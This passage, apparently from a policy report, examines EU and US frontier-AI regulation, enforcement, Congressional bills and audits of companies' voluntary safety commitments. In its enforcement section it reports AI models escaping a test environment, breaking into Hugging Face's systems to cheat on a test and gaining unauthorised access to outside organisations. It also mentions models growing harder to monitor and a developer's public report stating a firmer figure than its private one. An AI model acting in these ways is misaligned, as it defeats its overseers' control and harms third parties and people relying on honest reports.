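The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Twenty-six companies signed it, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how they do so by other means. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine.

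The Code has less legal weight than the presidency proposed in its November 2023 draft. Under that draft, the Commission would have presumed that a company following an approved code was obeying the law. Under the final Act, following the Code helps a company show that it is obeying the law but is not conclusive proof.

The AI Office can revise the Code without a new law by convening experts to redraft it. The Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judge whether the new version is adequate, without a vote in Parliament or the Council. If researchers find a better test for dangerous biological knowledge, the experts can add it to the next edition. The Commission expects a review at least every two years. This is close to the approach Reuel and Undheim recommended. But a new edition cannot create duties that are missing from the Act, and a company that dislikes it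 can decline to sign. Uuk concedes that critics have reason to ask whether a voluntary document can be relied on so heavily.

### A bad fit, or a law that adapted?

Before the final compromise, Boine and Rolnick compared the late additions to "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds similar problems in the finished law. Legislators had built the Act around systems with a known purpose. After ChatGPT, they added a second set of rules for models, assuming a fairly simple chain in which one company makes a model, another builds a system on it, and a third uses the system.

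Real products often combine several models, and large platforms host thousands of models made by others. AI agents, which work with little supervision, change tasks and settings as they go, so it is hard to say in advance whether their use is high-risk. Meyers and colleagues also find a gap in how the Act handles serious accidents. When a product built on a general-purpose model without systemic risk is involved in one, the Act does not require the product's maker and the model's developer to share what they know about it.

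Meyers and colleagues think legislators could have kept the original design by classifying each finished system by its use and holding its seller responsible. Legislators had reasons not to. Companies that sold systems said they could not answer for faults in someone else's model, and model developers said risks arose only once someone had built a system. Many people also believed that some dangers came from the model regardless of its use. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026, described below, supports that belief, since no customer had chosen a risky use.

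Uuk argues that the EU institutions saw a problem, changed the draft several times and created an office that can keep the rules up to date. Uuk therefore rejects the story that ChatGPT took the EU by surprise and exposed its law as obsolete. Uuk helped shape these provisions and so has an interest in the question, and CERRE received support for its paper from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

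The two sides largely agree about the history. Uuk is right that legislators changed the Commission's design, and successive Council texts show that they started doing so a year before ChatGPT. But a draft is much easier to change than a law that companies and officials already depend on, so the negotiations are weak evidence of how well the Act will adapt. Boine and Rolnick's claim of path dependence is strongest for 2020 and 2021, when the Commission kept its approach although GPT-3 was already available. Legislators later left that path, but they did so by layering new rules onto the original design rather than starting again.

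### What the omnibus delayed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change was a delay to the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

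The reform made mainly peripheral changes to the rules on general-purpose AI. Meyers and colleagues report that the Commission wanted to simplify the supervision of systems built on general-purpose models. According to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators were still arguing in April 2026 over whether the AI Office or national authorities should supervise a system whose provider had also made the underlying model. The duties on models themselves took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect a year later, both on the original schedule.

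The earliest rules are not always the hardest to change. The high-risk rules had been the core of the proposal since 2021, yet they proved easier to change than the chapter on general-purpose AI models, which legislators added in the last months of negotiation.

Part of the explanation is practical. The high-risk rules need technical standards for many industries and a supervisory authority in every member state. When the Commission proposed the delay, it was still consulting on how to apply these rules, and many governments had not named their authorities. The rules for general-purpose models needed only one code of practice and one office, both of which already existed.

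Timing also mattered, because the duties on models had been in force for more than three months when the Commission proposed the omnibus, and companies had already signed the Code and prepared their documents. To delay those duties, legislators would have had to suspend rules that companies were already following, whereas they could postpone the high-risk rules before those came into operation. The duties on models were embedded in Bell's sense, which does not depend on a rule's age.

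The number of companies affected probably also mattered. A few dozen developers make general-purpose models, while the high-risk rules will affect employers, banks, schools and hospitals across the EU. The duties on most models are also light, so there was less to gain from delaying them. The high-risk rules remain law, though, and the delay is only 12 to 16 months.

### Enforcement since August 2026

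Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, order a developer to reduce risks and, as a last resort, have a model removed from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

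Uuk put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in July 2026, with plans for over 140. The much lower figure in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) covers only the unit that evaluates models. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, who may alert it to systemic risks.

The first serious case arose before the powers took effect. In late July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on the test they were taking. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, adds that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside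 organisations that summer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. More than 30 companies, many of which had published little or nothing about their training data, had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protected those models from theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. A company that ignores a request will get a second one, and the Commission can fine it if it ignores that too.

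The Commission sharpened its language in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes spokesperson Thomas Regnier telling developers to "get their house in order" and saying that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

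In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders, also covered in the newsletter, urged the Commission to use all its powers and to develop ways of checking developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves.

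On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month. In October, the Commission had only asked questions, although some headlines announced an investigation. It has not yet fined a developer under these rules or ordered one to withdraw a model.

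There is also some doubt about whether the Act covers what happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The difficulty is probably that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. The presidency's draft of November 2023 already contained this exception, and Slovenia had proposed a similar one for AI systems in 2021. The exception may not help OpenAI much, since Stan describes one of the two models as the company's flagship, and a model already on sale is harder to call a research project.

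### Would the EU write the same rules today?

The chapter on models clearly derives from earlier drafts. In June 2023 Parliament defined a foundation model partly by its use for "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The same words appear in the presidency's draft that November, and the final Act changes only "distinctive" to "distinct". Lawmakers also had real alternatives. At different times the governments had favoured an exemption and extending the high-risk duties, and three of the largest member states had wanted a code of conduct instead of binding rules for models.

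The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models have outlasted the Parliament that helped write them. After the June 2024 elections, the next Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems but not those on general-purpose models. This is modest evidence of path dependence, because Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission throughout and many of the same officials still work on the Act.

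Replacing the rules would mean redirecting a specialised office and discarding compliance work at more than two dozen companies, which is a real but not prohibitive burden. The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules less than nine months after the Commission proposed it, which shows that the EU can amend the Act quickly when its institutions agree. The duties on models may have stayed in place mostly because few people with the power to change them wanted to.

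Legislators starting afresh in December 2026, with the Hugging Face break-in in mind, would almost certainly regulate the most capable models, as three American states have done without a product-safety law to build on. These legislators would have less reason to exempt models in development, and the laws in New York and Illinois already require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of using models internally. The EU's focus on when a product reaches the market comes from the design the Commission chose before ChatGPT. If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, that choice is a stronger example of path dependence than anything legislators added afterwards.

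## A repeal as a test: US federal policy after executive order 14110

The EU has not repealed its duties on general-purpose models, so it is hard to know what companies and officials would do without them. The United States offers a test, because President Trump revoked executive order 14110, the main federal measure of 2023, after less than 15 months. Anything that continues after a rule loses its legal force must have some other support, such as a separate law, an office with its own budget, or companies that find the practice useful.

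The repeal of executive order 14110 is an imperfect test of path dependence, because the election that led to it also brought in officials who disliked the order. A programme that stopped in 2025 may not have been well established, or its new managers may have been hostile to it. Survival is easier to interpret, because a programme that lasted under an unfriendly government probably depended on more than its original backers.

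### What the order required

One section of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, sets out the duties for frontier developers. They applied as soon as a company showed that it intended to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The company had to report its training plans, its security measures, its red-team results and who held the model's weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

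The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance was written, companies had to hand over the results of "any" tests they had run on certain dangers, including whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could exploit software flaws or could copy itself. The order's reporting section did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that ran none had no results to report.

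President Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industries that matter to national defence. He used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to order the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks.

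Because neither law required a new vote in Congress, Biden could act 11 months after the release of ChatGPT, and the next president could cancel the order on his first day.

### Which order revoked it?

Executive order 14179 of 23 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to executive order 14110 as already revoked. Summaries of American AI policy sometimes credit the revocation to executive order 14179, which is an understandable mistake because, according to its opening section, it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

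Trump revoked executive order 14110 on inauguration day in 2025, with executive order 14148. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 cancelled orders and memoranda, including others on Covid vaccination for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. In a letter to the Speaker of the House that March, Trump confirmed that 14148 had revoked the AI order.

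Executive order 14179 required officials to identify actions already taken under Biden's order that might conflict with the new policy of "global AI dominance", then suspend, revise or rescind them. Actions that did not conflict could stay in place.

Trump also noted in his letter that the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Biden's order had used for its cloud rules, remained in effect. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act either. A later president could probably have demanded the reports again on the same legal grounds.

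### What happened to each part

The reporting duty ended with the order. The Commerce Department had been trying to make it a permanent regulation. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed adding it to the bureau's rules on industrial surveys. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter and answered the bureau's follow-up questions. The rule was still a draft when Trump took office, and it was based mainly on the revoked order and the Defense Production Act.

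Developers had therefore been subject to the duty for about a year and never had a final federal format to build their systems around. No federal duty has replaced it. State laws in California, New York and Illinois revived part of it through incident reports and published safety frameworks, but they do not give the federal government advance notice of a training run. In the terms used for the measures of 2023, the reporting duty counts as dropped and partly revived, and the draft rule as dropped.

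NIST's AI guidance was voluntary, so the repeal did not change its legal force. The agency issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before Biden's executive order, and the framework's survival is therefore not a result of the order. NIST published a generative AI companion to the framework in July 2024. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but did not call for its withdrawal.

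Executive order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The office replaced both in April 2025, since even a government that wanted less regulation needed some rules for its own software.

Two days after the order, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that would do much of the testing the order called for. The order itself had not created the institute, which stayed open after the revocation. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign AI systems. The institute is the clearest case of a federal measure from 2023 that the government reworked. It could never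 compel companies to do anything, so developers had little reason to campaign for its closure.

### How licensing lost support

A licence goes much further than a duty to report, because a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, included licensing in their framework four months later.

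In July 2023, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Korinek and others, described a possible regulatory system with three parts: safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was the strongest option for the third part. Biden's later order covered reporting and began work on standards. Creating a licensing agency would have required an act of Congress, and Congress did not pass one.

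Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the first push for binding rules gained so little because it came too early. ChatGPT opened a "policy window", a period in which politicians were unusually willing to act, before most of the dangerous abilities existed. Advocates had to ask companies to accept paperwork and limits immediately in return for protection from future harms, so few voters would notice any benefit.

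To justify strict rules, advocates also had to describe vivid dangers. Their own papers were usually careful, but politicians remembered the worst scenarios. Leicht gives the example of AI-assisted work on pathogens. Advocates who had stressed this danger lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current models posed only limited biological risks.

Leicht also blames political alliances. Supporters of the EU's rules for general-purpose models had to help save the whole AI Act, including parts that business and right-wing parties disliked. In California, an actors' union supported SB 1047, which made it easier for critics to portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI down. Meanwhile, opponents got to know one another and learned which arguments worked.

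Leicht thought that advocates should have concentrated on institutions. The AI safety institutes had built up expertise without provoking much opposition, and a respected institute could advise governments when the next opportunity to make policy came. Events largely confirmed this part of the essay seven weeks after it appeared, when the revocation ended the reporting duty but left the American institute in place.

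Leicht also suspected that critics of SB 1047 would mobilise again "at a moment's notice" against the next attempt to pass a safety law, and would be more effective. Governor Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53 less than a year after the essay appeared. The law's lighter duties are a likely reason, which fits Leicht's view that obligations and penalties provoke resistance.

By 2025 OpenAI, once the industry's best-known supporter of licensing, no longer supported the strictest version of the idea, and no government had yet tried licensing. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

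### The fight over state laws

With no federal rules for frontier models expected, Congress began to argue over whether federal law should override state rules, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Trump then turned to executive power, issuing executive order 14365 on 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

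CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws hold companies back.

Privacy campaigners dispute that a president or federal agency can override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal scheme could override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this either.

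Federal pressure may still have had some effect without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a lighter one based on notices to the public. California, New York and Illinois kept their frontier laws. A president could cancel executive order 14110 with one line in a list, but some of its ideas are now in state laws, which he cannot remove without a court or Congress.

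### A voluntary test and an abrupt ban

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with cyber capabilities that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes as unprecedented. Administration officials who had dismissed warnings about AI and national security began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. Although the administration had promised to remove barriers, some of these officials revived the idea of licensing and considered a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before a company can sell it.

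Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called Trump beforehand. An earlier draft included a request for access to models 90 days in advance, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

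Executive order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary scheme that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they plan to share it with "other trusted partners". That date may be earlier than the public release. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers. Agencies had until 1 August to design it.

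| | Executive order 14110 (2023) | Executive order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a computing threshold, until Commerce chose other criteria | Those that pass a classified threshold of cyber ability |
| What the government gets | Information about training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Main agency | Commerce Department | NSA |
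| Power to stop a release | None stated | None, and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing |

The newer order is weaker than Biden's because companies can refuse, but those that agree give the government more. Officials with access to a model can run their own tests, whereas under Biden's order they had to rely on the developer's results. Google and Microsoft were among the companies that had already agreed in May to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

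Ten days after signing the order, the administration went much further when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" and objects that officials improvised it with powers meant for other purposes, without due process for the company.

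This episode is strong evidence against the view that opposing a licensing law keeps the government out of release decisions. The administration had ruled out mandatory licensing under its own order, but within two weeks it blocked a model. Without a law, it had no published standard for blocking the model, and Anthropic had no set procedure for an appeal.

### What Congress has proposed

On 4 June, two days after the executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page text combined safety rules for frontier developers with three years of preemption. It would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

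Bullock considers its safety rules the best federal proposal so far. They would have made CAISI permanent, moved it out of NIST and given it $100 million a year. CAISI would also have licensed "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess whether a developer manages its risks adequately. The 2026 draft thus revived the idea of licensing, but for auditors instead of developers. Bullock found one large gap in the draft, which did not make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate.

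Bullock nevertheless opposed the draft because of its preemption clause. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that had been treated inhumanely. The court reasoned that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law stopped states from doing. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on the safety of chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train the model.

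Bullock worries more broadly that a federal law blocking state AI laws might lock in the standards of 2026 while models kept improving, because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. The draft's three-year limit would have eased this problem, but Congress could have extended the limit.

In July Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the frontier provisions. States could not impose new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still make other AI laws. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomed some of the changes but pointed out that the three-year limit was gone. He also objected that preemption would begin at once, while the new market for auditors would take years to develop.

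The bill would let the government stop a model, a power Bullock had not listed among the main risk provisions of the June draft. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the very largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier at all times. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only on a new finding.

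The FRONTIER Act would let a developer go ahead unless the government intervened, whereas a licensing system would require the developer to satisfy the government first. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill would probably prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 decision on those grounds.

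Senators have discussed giving the government a stronger power, to block the release of certain unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would let developers challenge a block in federal court, and would also require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

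Politico published Anthropic's own proposal for an AI safety bill on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that, under the proposal, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

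On 19 November Trahan published a plan to change the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause from a ceiling to a floor. If the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, a ceiling would stop a state from requiring them within 24 hours, while a floor would allow it. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports but about fewer kinds of incident. Somebody would then have to decide whether the state's law was more protective, and companies would probably ask a court.

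| Measure | Power over a dangerous model | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order 14409 | None | None | In force, voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Assessments by licensed auditors | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Temporary suspension by the Secretary of Commerce | As introduced, bars new duties in three areas with no end date | Before the House, not passed; Trahan has proposed a new preemption clause |
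| Senate draft | Government could block a release | Would override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Anthropic's bill | Government could block a model through a court | Would override some state laws | Leaked; the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws |
| Trahan's November plan | Builds on the FRONTIER Act | Keeps state laws that are more protective | Summary published, full text not released |

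None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the new House.

### Old wording, new reasons

The dates help separate what the 2026 proposals inherited from what prompted them. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support the June draft, and Obernolte had spent months before that looking for a Democratic partner. The White House also changed its tone after the same model appeared. New capabilities therefore best explain the timing of both the draft and executive order 14409. The break-in at Hugging Face became public only in late July, so it cannot explain either, though it may have made senators more willing to consider blocking a model.

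Public opinion probably helped sustain interest in the subject. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. But the poll appeared after most of these proposals, and people who worry about the speed of AI may still disagree about audits or preemption. The midterm elections explain the November plan more directly. Trahan had accepted broad preemption to win Republican support, which a Democratic majority made less necessary.

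The content of the bills has older sources. Bullock finds that parts of the June draft repeat SB 53 almost word for word, and the figure of 10^26 operations goes back to Biden's order. These passages pass the test of descent, though they reached Congress by way of California. The power to block models resembles the licensing proposals of 2023, but no Senate text has been published, so its wording can't be traced, and Mythos gave senators an obvious reason to come up with the idea independently.

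Licensing was a real alternative for the United States in 2023, supported by two senators from different parties and the head of the best-known AI company. It never became law, so nothing preserved the option when OpenAI changed its mind, and it disappeared.

The reporting duty fails the tests of survival and switching. It ended when Biden left office, and revoking it took one line in an order that also revoked 77 other executive actions. Companies had no reason to defend the duty because it gave them no benefit. If the Commerce Department had completed its rule in 2024, Trump's officials would have needed a formal process to repeal it, and developers might by then have had a system for quarterly reports. Even then, developers probably would not have fought to keep the rule.

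The institute did outlast its backers, which is better evidence for path dependence. It already had staff who could test models when politicians became interested again, and the June draft would have turned it into a regulator. This fits quite well with Pierson's argument that agencies use their expertise to win further tasks. Later events fit less well, because Trump gave the lead in testing to the NSA, and the FRONTIER Act would put rulemaking and the licensing of auditors under a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

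The House's June draft also includes a protection that Biden's order lacked. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explains that state attorneys general could enforce the law alongside the federal government, which would not be "a single point of failure". If Congress passes a version with this provision, repeal will be much harder than it was for Biden's order, because a later president could not revoke the law and an administration that declined to enforce it could not stop the states from doing so.

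The Trump administration came closer than most governments to starting afresh. It had revoked the reporting duty and spent a year opposing state rules, yet within two months of the Mythos announcement it was asking for early access to models. A government that had done nothing in 2023 would probably have reacted to a model with Mythos's abilities in much the same way. But it would have had less reason to choose 10^26 operations as a threshold, or to use California's wording for a safety framework.

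## Audits of company conduct: from voluntary commitments to legal duties

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 never depended on executive order 14110, so President Trump's revocation of the order did not affect them. No law enforces these promises, so their effect depends on what the companies did afterwards. Outsiders have tried to check this in several ways.

### What the companies promised

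Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments:

1. Test models with red teams from inside and outside the company.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff.
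4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish what models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text's model-specific commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing new models without having to test them. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the company's own best, so weaker developers also had commitments to meet. Under both versions, a company could release a cheaper model slightly less powerful than its flagship without any new duty, even if far more people used it.

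The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify whether a state law would count. A developer could therefore argue that California's SB 53 has already replaced some of the commitments.

In May 2024, the UK and South Korea obtained a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the 16 signatories included Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, and all promised to publish safety frameworks. A framework typically names some dangerous abilities, the tests that would reveal them, and the safeguards the company will apply if a model has them. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. Taken literally, this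 could require a company to stop work on a product, which nothing in the 2023 text did. However, each company would judge whether its own safeguards were good enough. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on those promises. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children.

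They then looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 (75.6%). Since roughly half the answers were yes, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. All four authors discussed the remaining 117 scores until they agreed. They blame many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

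| Company | Questions met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 66.7% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

The average was 53.3%. The six highest-scoring companies, which are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but the paper's averages are consistent only with a score of 50%.

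The weakest area was the protection of model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. The second weakest was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4% and eight companies scoring zero. These low scores are more surprising, because a reward scheme works better when people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risks listed in the commitments, and only they shared non-public information with the government in a way that met the standard.

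The companies' highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. But half of the companies made no models that generate either, and they got full credit by default. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment.

Some of the low scores arose because the commitments did not suit the companies that made them. A firm that mostly builds products on other companies' models, for example, has few model weights of its own to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the kind of company they apply to, define what counts as fulfilling them, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

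### What public documents leave out

A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security would score zero on protecting model weights if it disclosed nothing, and one with mediocre security might score well by publishing a detailed web page. Companies had promised to publish information mainly under the sixth commitment, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences in full. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to satisfy two of the three security questions, so companies could disclose some information safely.

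High scores need just as much caution, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The same problem affects comparisons of safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an update on the elements that developers' frameworks have in common. Such a comparison can show that most companies promise to test for a danger, but not that the tests were any good. To judge the tests, a reviewer needs to examine the company's evidence, as METR has done for several of Anthropic's risk reports.

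In a report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence in the report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had drawn on a survey of how its staff used the model, which had a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A yes-or-no audit would probably have given Anthropic full credit for publishing a safety evaluation.

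Anthropic's next report, in August, gave the public a firmer answer about how much AI was speeding up the company's research than Anthropic had given its reviewer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public text put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

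### Outside testing since 2023

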